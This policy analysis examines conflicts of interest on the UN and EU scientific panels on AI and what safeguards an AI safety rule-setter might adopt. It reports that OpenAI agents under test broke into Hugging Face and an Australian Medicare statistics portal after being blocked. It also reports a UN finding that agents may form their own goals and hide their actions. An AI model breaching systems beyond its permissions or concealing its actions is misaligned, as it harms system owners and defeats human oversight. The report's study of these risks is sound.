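- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must continue to do so after appointment.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee.
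- Companies, foundations and states may all give money, but the contributions should be public.

The limit on shared affiliations stops one company from dominating the panel, but it doesn't limit how many seats the industry as a whole can hold. In theory, twenty AI companies could fill all 40 seats with two employees each.

The UN General Assembly asks candidates for the UN panel to disclose their conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that could make a member less impartial. A candidate who sincerely believes that a consulting fee doesn't affect her judgement might leave it out. The FAQ describes a somewhat broader duty to disclose any interest that could create a conflict. WHO's form covers every relevant interest, and WHO then decides which ones are conflicts.

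The resolution does not specify who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. WHO, the IPCC and the European Medicines Agency have detailed rules on these points.

Members also have a duty under general UN rules. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member who keeps this promise would refuse an order from her employer but, like the engineer on ICAO's Surveillance Panel, would still depend on that employer for her salary and next promotion.

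### Members who work for AI companies

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Guterres then proposed 40 names in February 2026. At a press conference, he described the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to a UN transcript.

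That is true only in the sense that they do not formally represent their employers. Four members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists these four and at least two others with posts at companies that develop AI:

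| Member | Company | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a Stanford professor |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank (Russia) | Managing director for human-centric AI |
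| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing (Spain) | Co-founder and chief scientific officer; also a professor |

Several academics on the panel have also started businesses. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has directed a research laboratory since 2023. The UN's biographies don't list shares, consulting fees or research grants, so nobody outside the UN can tell how many of the 40 members receive money from AI developers.

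Having some company employees on the panel probably makes it better informed, because a few firms train the most capable models and their staff know things about the process that they have not published. The six company employees among the 40 members could not win a vote on their own, and their employers are publicly known. But the panel publishes what it calls a broad consensus, so a small group could soften a sentence by objecting to it, and readers would not know who had objected.

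The UN could have barred employees of AI providers from its panel, as the EU does for its own scientific panel. Under that rule, all six people in the table would probably have been ineligible, though the UN panel could still have asked them for evidence.

### Ties to governments

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and complained of the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

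Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but was concerned about a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. The panel's only Russian member is Neznamov, who chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission and works for a state-controlled Russian bank. Even if he owned no shares in the bank, he might hesitate to support a finding that embarrassed the Russian government. A disclosure form that covered only payments from companies could miss this divided loyalty.

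Other members besides Neznamov have ties to a government. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Such ties could expose members to very different amounts of pressure, and a democratic government is less likely to punish a scientist for an unwelcome finding. But the resolution has no separate test for government posts, so the UN would have to assess each one under the general rule on professional interests. The IPCC had a similar problem with leaders who also negotiated for their countries.

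### Donors and secretariat

The resolution provided no new money for the panel. It instructed Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. At the February press conference, a journalist asked how the UN could afford this when it was running out of money, and Guterres replied that there would be many ways to find funds.

The last page of the preliminary report, published in July 2026, acknowledges financial and in-kind support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from a private philanthropic fund, the Omidyar Network Fund. It does not disclose the amounts. Some of the support may be ordinary. Spain, for example, had offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting. The amounts matter because losing a donor that pays for most of the secretariat would be much harder to absorb than losing a free meeting venue.

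None of the four is an AI developer. However, the resolution expressly invites the private sector to contribute, so a developer could fund the panel's work as long as the UN disclosed the gift. WHO would refuse company money for work on a guideline. The panel writes assessments rather than standards, so the risk is smaller, but an assessment funded by a developer would still convince few people.

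The secretariat is another possible source of institutional conflict. Oweke says member states preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies rather than have the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run it, because UN bodies compete for money and mandates on AI. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO, and two of its officials handle fundraising and logistics. An office that hopes for a larger role in AI policy could benefit from a report that called for more UN involvement.

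The UN has taken some precautions. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval. Three people from the UN University help with drafting and editing. They answer to the panel on content, although the university remains their employer for administrative purposes.

### Who writes the panel's rules

The resolution did not set the panel's rules of procedure or describe how to adopt them. Oweke contrasts this with the IPCC and with IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity. In both, a plenary of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest, and a smaller bureau administers them. The AI panel has no plenary, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply the rules without guidance from governments.

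Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the talks well but was also a party to them. He reports that his bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say over nominations. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, but governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text.

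A plenary of governments would have given the rules more authority, since the panel's members could not have written them to suit themselves. It would also have given governments a way to influence a panel that was supposed to be independent of them. At the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and an assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The AI panel, by contrast, produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting in March 2026.

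The drawback of this speed was that members started work on the report before anyone outside could see how the panel would handle their interests. The panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure since then. It could still adopt some without asking the General Assembly, and the co-chairs may find it easier than some of their colleagues to propose strict ones, since neither works for a large technology company.

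### Five proposals from critics

The most detailed criticism came a week after the report, when Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They object that the report names donors without giving amounts or conditions, and contains no declarations of members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture, but that the public has to take the panel's independence on trust.

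Critics also say that the report's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on figures from developers or people close to them, even though the report itself warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. If the critics are right, companies could influence the panel's conclusions without having an employee on it. A declaration form would not reveal this, because the interest belongs to whoever produced the data, not to the member who cites it.

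Their five proposals are:

1. Publish a method for assessing evidence, choosing priorities and reaching conclusions when members disagree.
2. Publish records of how the panel prepares its reports, including meeting summaries and its responses to expert comments.
3. Present disagreements openly, with the evidence for each position.
4. Publish every member's declaration of interests and the amount and conditions of each donation, and set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal.
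5. Pool or ring-fence donations so that no government's money is tied to a particular output, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

The third proposal would help with conflicts of interest. If all the company employees on the panel took one side of a dispute and most academics took the other, readers could decide how much weight to give the disagreement. The current report says only that no member is expected to endorse every point. Publishing records of deliberation is riskier because an employee may speak less freely if her company can read what she said.

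Pooling donations would make it harder for one donor to ask for a particular brief. Tucker and colleagues also complain that three high-income governments and a fund with roots in technology wealth support a panel that warns about concentrated power. Pooling would do less about that, because money from the same four donors would still come from rich countries and the technology sector.

Tucker and colleagues assign the first three proposals to the panel and the last two to member states and the UN secretariat. This may give the panel too little responsibility. If Oweke is right that the panel's leaders have to write the rules of procedure, they could create a conflict-of-interest committee themselves, and members could publish their own declarations at any time.

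The critics disclose their own connections. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and *Tech Policy Press*, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both connections arguably give the critics more reason to support the panel than to attack it.

The panel does not appear to have answered these questions in public, but UN documents partly answer some of them. One is whether states can filter the panel's conclusions, as governments do with the IPCC's summary. The preliminary report states that the panel had full discretion over its contents.

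### A brief about one company

The missing rules became more important on 21 September 2026, when the panel published its first thematic brief. It concerns an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that OpenAI's case involved overlooked cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

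Members who work for Google DeepMind and Meta have interests on both sides of this brief. Their employers compete with OpenAI and might benefit from harsh findings about its security. But they also train AI agents, so they might prefer the panel to blame one company's mistakes rather than the industry's methods. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so the member who works there has different incentives. It is unclear whether any of these members took part in the drafting or withdrew from it.

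The brief's conclusions do not seem to favour the industry, which is some evidence that companies did not influence it. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders could compare the final text with earlier drafts.

Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The acknowledgement claimed in the headline could range from confirming that members had disclosed interests, as the resolution requires, to admitting that nobody had managed them. If the UN had published the declarations in February, the argument could have been about particular ties and how serious they were.

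Members' public remarks raise the same difficulty. At an event on the day of the brief, Barral criticized alarming language about AI and said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, also objected there to talk of killer robots. Barral may well have been giving her honest scientific opinion, but because she is a Google DeepMind executive, listeners might suspect her of defending her industry.

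Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, illustrates the separate problem of strong opinions. He is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and has chaired the International AI Safety Report, another expert assessment for governments. He also signed the scientists' letter in October that called for an international oversight body. The UN panel may not prescribe policy, but a member who serves in a personal capacity can do so under his own name. The IPCC would call such strong opinions bias rather than a conflict of interest. Tucker and colleagues similarly observe that the safety report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matches the research of some of its most prominent members, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

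### The EU's independence test

The EU has its own scientific panel of independent experts, which supports enforcement of the AI Act. The panel can alert the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, to a model that may pose a systemic risk. It also advises on how to classify and evaluate models. This advice could lead to legal duties for a particular company, so a biased member could do more direct harm than one on the UN panel.

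The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 (2025) allows up to 60 experts on the scientific panel. Under the Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), members serve in a personal capacity for two years, which the Commission may renew. From the day they apply until they leave, they may not be employed by, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the ban on contracts could exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, though the Commission presumably does not intend this.

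Candidates must also complete a declaration of interests. It covers:

- jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and legal work in the past five years
- seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies in the past five years
- research support in the past five years, for the candidate or the candidate's institution
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5 percent of its votes
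- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- expert testimony and posts in which the candidate defended an interest or opinion
- relevant interests of a spouse, parent or child

The Commission rejects incomplete forms. Its definition of a conflict of interest includes apparent conflicts, where people may "reasonably" perceive an interest as a threat to independence. If officials find a conflict, they can refuse to appoint the candidate or appoint them with restrictions, such as exclusion from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission can also dismiss a member who stops being independent and choose a replacement from a reserve list.

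Members' declarations and CVs are on a public website for as long as the members serve. The Commission asks search engines not to list the declarations, so a search for a member's name should not bring them up. This seems a reasonable way to protect privacy while still letting anyone read the declarations on the site.

The panel adopts its rules of procedure by a simple majority, but its secretariat must propose them and agree to them. Under the regulation, the European Commission (2025) requires those rules to apply its principles for experts. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, which also identifies and manages conflicts of interest. Members therefore cannot relax the rules on their own, whereas the UN panel's leaders could. But this arrangement also makes the panel less independent of the Commission, whose enforcement work it is supposed to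 inform.

### The same expert under both systems

A professor might advise an AI developer one day a month, own €8,000 of its shares and run a laboratory with a grant from the company.

She could join the UN panel. She would have to disclose anything she considered a conflict of interest, but the resolution would not bar her or require anyone to restrict her work. The public would probably see a short biography that mentioned her university.

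She could not join the EU panel while her consulting contract lasted. If she ended it the day before applying, she would pass the independence test but would have to declare the contract for the next five years. She would not have to list her shares under investments, because they are below the threshold, but she might mention them under the general question at the end of the form. She would have to list the grant, whatever its size. The Commission could then keep her away from work on that developer's models.

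| Rule | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI developers | May join, with at most two members per affiliation | May not join |
| Consultants to AI developers | May join if they disclose conflicts | May not join while under contract |
| Declaration of interests | At nomination and afterwards | With the application, before appointment and after any change |
| Publication | No members' declarations found | On a Commission website during the member's term |
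| Recusal and dismissal | Not in the resolution; no later rules found | Restrictions on meetings, drafting and votes; dismissal for loss of independence |
| Funding | Voluntary gifts, including from companies | The Commission pays for assigned tasks and travel |

The EU test is stricter on current jobs than on past ones. A researcher who left a developer last month after ten years may have friends there, and perhaps shares worth far more than €10,000. She would have to declare the job and the shares, but neither would automatically exclude her. Commission officials would have to decide how much of the panel's work she could do, and others could use the published form to judge whether the officials had been too lenient.

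The test also deprives the panel of some expertise, since it excludes everyone who currently builds models for a company. The panel can partly make up for this by holding hearings with outside stakeholders, as long as it publishes the conclusions. A developer's engineer could explain a new training method at a hearing and leave before the members decided what to recommend. This resembles WHO's evidence-only option.

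### Companies that speak for themselves

Independence tests do not cover meetings in which companies openly represent their own interests. One example is the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025 that helps companies comply with the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the working groups that drafted the code, and model providers had separate workshops with these chairs. Campaign groups objected that this gave the companies privileged access. Consulting the providers was practical because they would have to carry out the measures, but the separate workshops gave them more time with the drafters than most participants had.

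A company lawyer at one of those workshops had no conflict of interest, just as a lobbyist has none. A stricter declaration form for the chairs would not have changed how much time each side had with them.

ITU has gone further in giving companies a formal role. In 2026 it convened an AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by the chief executive of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda. According to Common Dreams, an American news site critical of large technology companies, the commission's members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. Governments and the public can at least see whom these people work for. But ITU also supplies staff to the scientific panel's secretariat, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on that panel. Salesforce therefore has a role in both bodies, and the resolution's limit of two members per affiliation applies only to the panel.

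## Which safeguards suit an AI safety rule-setter

The tobacco treaty keeps tobacco companies out of policymaking, while the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets company employees vote on draft standards. An international body setting safety rules for advanced AI could copy either approach. The choice depends largely on whether the companies that develop the most capable models are more like cigarette makers or aircraft manufacturers. The case for excluding the tobacco industry rests on four claims: its product kills people who use it as intended, its profits depend on that use, it has a record of deceiving governments, and regulators can get the facts without giving it a say.

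### Harm, profit and conduct

People mostly use AI models for ordinary tasks such as writing and programming, and most of that use does no obvious harm. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare large technology companies with tobacco companies, but they concede that most people consider the technology industry's overall effect positive. They add that a smoker's death is much easier to point to than the damage an algorithm does to a democracy.

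An AI safety body would deal mainly with dangers from people misusing models and from models doing things nobody asked for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares advanced models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if designed or operated badly. His position gives him an interest in this comparison, but on present evidence it is closer than the comparison with cigarettes. He also thinks the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear material that could be used in a weapon, which would call for stricter rules.

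Customers pay for AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, partly because agents keep trying when something blocks them. The same persistence can take an agent past a barrier it should not cross, such as the security on somebody's computer, though the developer earns nothing from the break-in itself. Testing also takes time, and a company that cuts it short may release its model before its rivals do. Aircraft manufacturers face similar temptations, but a crash kills their customers' passengers and is widely reported. Much of the harm from AI would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and they might not notice it for months. In this respect, AI developers are probably most like aircraft manufacturers in debates over noise, which mostly affects people who aren't the manufacturers' customers.

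The tobacco industry's deception is well documented because lawsuits made its internal papers public. No comparable collection exists for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture, in which regulators come to serve an industry instead of the public. They examined 100 news articles published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 instances of 27 tactics. One of the two most common categories was framing public debate, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, which a company may sincerely believe. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

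For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many were concerned about the industry's influence. Wei and colleagues also note that companies often support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

The conduct of individual companies is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a critic's complaints about the company. They include a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of US state law and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Anthropic's models on a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Amodei replied with his own list, including Anthropic's support for a Californian safety law, its delayed release of a model and its refusal to sell to companies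 based in China. He has also warned that AI misbehaviour could in extreme cases threaten humanity, whereas cigarette makers spent years disputing that their product was dangerous. This record justifies checking what developers say, but it is much weaker than the evidence behind the tobacco treaty.

### Who holds the facts

AI differs most from tobacco in how much regulators depend on the industry. A government laboratory can buy a packet of cigarettes and test it, but it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer provides access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, a developer whose model crosses a danger threshold applies safeguards and then evaluates whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer makes that judgement, though outside assessors may support it.

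Companies also control most of the computing power needed to study large models. Wei and colleagues report that academics often depend on collaboration with industry because universities lack computers on this scale. The critic's list about Anthropic includes a set of computing deals worth $500 billion, far more than any university could afford.

In a brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel reports that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it have interests of their own.

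A case in Australia illustrates how governments depend on companies for information about AI accidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When it could not get some of the information it was looking for, it broke into the system behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI sent the notice by email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. It said it had spent the month between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

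The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. But the government had not detected the intrusion. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The government relied on the company both to learn of the incident and to understand it, whereas an air accident investigator has wreckage to examine and does not need the manufacturer to report the crash.

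OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Both companies said evaluators should be free to publish their findings. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.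 OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

The agreements that followed vary. Six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received work laptops, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may then describe in general terms what it removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that carries out narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

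OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These arrangements suggest that people who do not work for a developer can study its systems from the inside, so a committee could learn much of what a company knows without giving the company a seat. However, the arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic pays one of them, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already had a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open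 letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, covers OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October. Two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

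An international body would need its own legal right to inspect models, interview staff and receive incident reports. Otherwise a developer could cooperate less as soon as the findings became awkward.

### Exclusion, membership and a middle position

Advocates of a tobacco-style firewall can make their case without showing that AI companies lie. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money can influence even honest researchers, because academics who need grants have a reason to choose questions that funders like. They looked at computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received direct funding from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial connection when past jobs and student grants were included. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore favour "sequestration", which means ending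 or severely limiting commercial ties instead of disclosing and managing them.

Birhane and colleagues draw similar lessons from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They call for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between governments and companies.

A strict firewall that barred anyone who had ever had a financial tie to these companies would exclude all but one of the 33 researchers in the university sample. The field as a whole is probably less dependent on industry, since the sample comes from four elite universities, and a rule limited to recent ties would bar fewer people. But Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research is nearly impossible without access to systems that companies protect as trade secrets. They suggest laws that would force companies to open those systems to unaffiliated academics. Such laws would make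 a firewall much more practical.

Developers who want regulation often prefer the comparison with aviation. Amodei proposes that qualified third parties test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Governments could block a release, and companies would have to report safety incidents promptly. He uses the US Federal Aviation Administration as his example, so his argument supports a strong regulator, but it does not show that developers should vote on the tests, as they could under ICAO's practice.

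The case for giving company experts a vote is mainly practical. An engineer who has trained a large model may see at once that a proposed test is easy to cheat or would take six months to run. Rival companies on an ICAO panel also check each other. AI companies have competing interests too, but they all gain from secrecy and late deadlines, and few of their customers know enough about training to contradict them.

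Keeping developers out could also give other interests more influence. One argument against central regulation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is that education, healthcare, finance, law and the media all have reasons to sway a central AI regulator, because AI threatens their business. This is at least as good an argument for asking every candidate about their finances, including a lawyer whose firm could lose work to AI.

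Open consultation seems to be a fairly safe way to hear from companies. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it counted citations and could not observe private meetings. Wei and colleagues' interviewees were more concerned about less formal channels. Experts named advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, in 13 of the 17 interviews. In 15, they named agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems policymakers discuss.

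While states were still negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a middle position in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's drafting committee would exclude anyone who currently works for industry or government, or earns significant consulting fees from either, but would accept former employees. A separate industry council of large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI would meet at least three times a year and comment on the committee's working draft. Specialist working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three experts with ties to industry or civil society.

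The UN did not adopt these limits, but they fit the evidence better than either extreme. Regulators need developers' knowledge, which developers can provide without voting.

### Witnesses, declarations and recusal

An AI safety rule-setter could take evidence from companies but keep them off its drafting committees. This would prevent employees from negotiating the wording of tests their own companies must pass. WHO already limits company employees to supplying information for its guidelines. The rule-setter would lose little expertise if it published its drafts and let companies point out errors, as ICAO does before it adopts a standard.

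A company that only gives evidence can still choose what to disclose. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies that shared examples of responsible use but withheld information about their training data. An AI body would need the power to demand answers and staff who could check them, which many parties to the tobacco treaty still lack.

Public, itemized declarations would expose ties that committee members might not think of as payments. An AI rule-setter's form should cover computing credits, early access to unreleased models and grants from foundations that hold a developer's shares. The rule-setter should also ask for amounts and dates, since the IPCC learned little from broad yes-or-no questions. Birhane and colleagues want declarations in regulatory processes and at scientific conferences, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation*.

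Some experts would refuse to publish their financial interests, but the European Medicines Agency requires this and still finds people to evaluate medicines. Declaring a conflict doesn't remove it, so an AI safety rule-setter would also need recusal rules for experts with conflicts.

Recusal works best when a decision concerns one company. If a committee were investigating an accident at OpenAI, it could ask members with ties to OpenAI or its competitors to leave. WHO does much the same when it keeps an expert out of the discussion of one drug. A general safety threshold affects every developer, so a member with a stake in any of them would have to miss the most important decision on the agenda. For these decisions, recusal would exclude nearly as much expertise as a ban.

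The committee could question conflicted members and then vote without them. It would lose less expertise this way, but only if it had already recruited enough unconflicted members who could understand the answers.

### Shares, computing power and funding

A ban on shares in AI developers would remove one of the most direct financial interests. A single safety threshold could delay a product and lower its developer's value, and some developers are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars. The ban should cover voting members and the staff who draft for them, with an exception for broad investment funds. The body would lose little expertise, because most people could sell their shares in order to serve.

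Former employees of private companies are an exception, since they may have no way to sell their shares. Stock-market listings would make selling easier, and Anthropic has filed for one. Until then, a former employee with unsold shares could give evidence but not vote. Putting the shares in a trust would not help much because the owner would still know what the trust held.

Anthropic accepts a similar principle for its own evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, they must be independent of the company and may not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding. It is unclear how Anthropic reconciles this with paying Accenture. Among intergovernmental bodies, the tobacco treaty's guidelines have the clearest rule on selling shares, though governments have applied them poorly overall.

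Limits on grants of computing power would have greater drawbacks, since a complete ban would exclude many of the people who study large models outside the companies. But these grants may influence an academic more than a consulting fee would, because a company can end a laboratory's research by withdrawing the computing time it provides. None of the bodies described so far has tested a rule specific to computing grants. WHO's declaration form covers support in kind, so it would probably reveal a grant but would not reduce the academic's dependence on it.

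A better solution would be a public pool of computing power. Governments could buy some of it and require developers to contribute the rest, and an independent committee would decide who could use it. Academics would then not depend on any particular company for computing power. The pool would take years to build. In the meantime, the body could accept academics with grants but bar them from voting on thresholds.

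Pooled funding would stop a donor from paying for the particular standard it cares about. It would not reduce the body's access to expertise and might pay for more. But if the pool's money came from AI companies, the body would still depend on the industry.

A compulsory levy on companies would work better than gifts from them, because states would set the rate and no company could threaten to withhold payment after an unwelcome decision. The IAEA recommends a similar arrangement for national nuclear regulators. Money from governments also needs limits, since a body that gets half its budget from one state will hesitate to criticize that state's developers. Pooling contributions would prevent the kind of earmarking that gives donors influence over WHO's work.

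### Job moves and delegates' pay

A cooling-off period would discourage an official from writing a lenient rule for a company she hopes to join. Such moves already happen in AI policy. Birhane and colleagues report that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French developer Mistral. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Some other interviewees did not consider such moves a major problem yet. One expected more of them once rules existed, since companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

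A ban on joining industry afterwards could deter recruits, because a body that already pays less than industry would also be asking them to give up their next job. A one-year ban with pay, limited to companies affected by the official's work, would deter fewer people. Existing practice offers little evidence either way, since neither the UN Secretariat's rule nor the tobacco guidelines stop an official who wrote a standard from joining a company it affects. The European Medicines Agency temporarily restricts the work of people who join it from companies, but still lets them do some of it.

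An AI safety rule-setter could state in its list of participants who pays each delegate's salary and travel. This would reveal company employees who attend as representatives of a state, a realistic concern in AI because Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies help to fund technical posts inside government. The body would lose no expertise, because these delegates could still attend, and other states could take their employers' interests into account.

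States may resist requiring their delegates to disclose interests, as they did at the tobacco conference, where declarations remain optional. An AI body would have a better chance of getting disclosure if its founding treaty required it, because states would have accepted the rule before they had any particular delegate to protect.

### Keeping safety apart from promotion

Barring the rule-setter from promoting AI would protect it from a conflict within its own mandate. Governments want both AI investment and AI safety. Australia, for example, set up a task force to investigate OpenAI's breaches while also wanting American AI companies to invest in research there. An international body that had promised to spread AI to poorer countries would face similar pressure when a strict test threatened to delay a popular model.

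The IAEA has written demanding safety standards while promoting nuclear energy, but doing both has damaged trust in it. An AI rule-setter would do better with its own head, budget and governing board, and could leave development projects to other UN agencies.

If one organization helped countries use AI and another regulated it, specialists in the first would be less likely to share what they learn with the regulators, though the two organizations could exchange data. The political drawback may be larger, because a body that only imposed restrictions might attract fewer members than the IAEA, which also offers technical help.

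### Four candidates for one committee

A committee has to decide how well a model may perform on a test of dangerous capabilities before its developer must add safeguards. Setting the threshold too high would exempt risky models, while setting it too low would make developers pay for precautions they may not need. Four people apply to join the committee: an employee of a developer, an academic who uses computing power donated by that developer, a former employee who still holds shares in it, and a national delegate on loan from it and still on its payroll.

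The table applies each body's existing rules to them. "Text" marks what the rules state, and "inference" marks how they would probably apply here. The tobacco column treats the developer as if it were a tobacco company, and the ICAO column uses the 2014 panel directives.

| Candidate | WHO | Tobacco treaty (FCTC) | ICAO | EU AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Text: may supply information if WHO cannot do the work without it, but may not decide. Inference: explains the test, then leaves | Text: governments should not appoint industry employees to policy committees. Inference: her employer may still have to hand over test data | Text: an industry association may nominate her as a full member with a vote. Inference: votes on a threshold her employer must meet | Text: may not join; the panel may hold hearings with outsiders. Inference: gives evidence at a hearing |
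| Academic with a computing grant | Text: must declare research support; WHO may limit her role. Inference: helps with the evidence but does not vote on the threshold | Text: officials should refuse industry payments and free services. Inference: cannot join while the grant lasts | Text: no declaration required. Inference: full member, and colleagues may not know about the grant | Text: must declare research support and may have no contract with an AI provider. Inference: barred if she signed the grant agreement herself; otherwise may join with restrictions |
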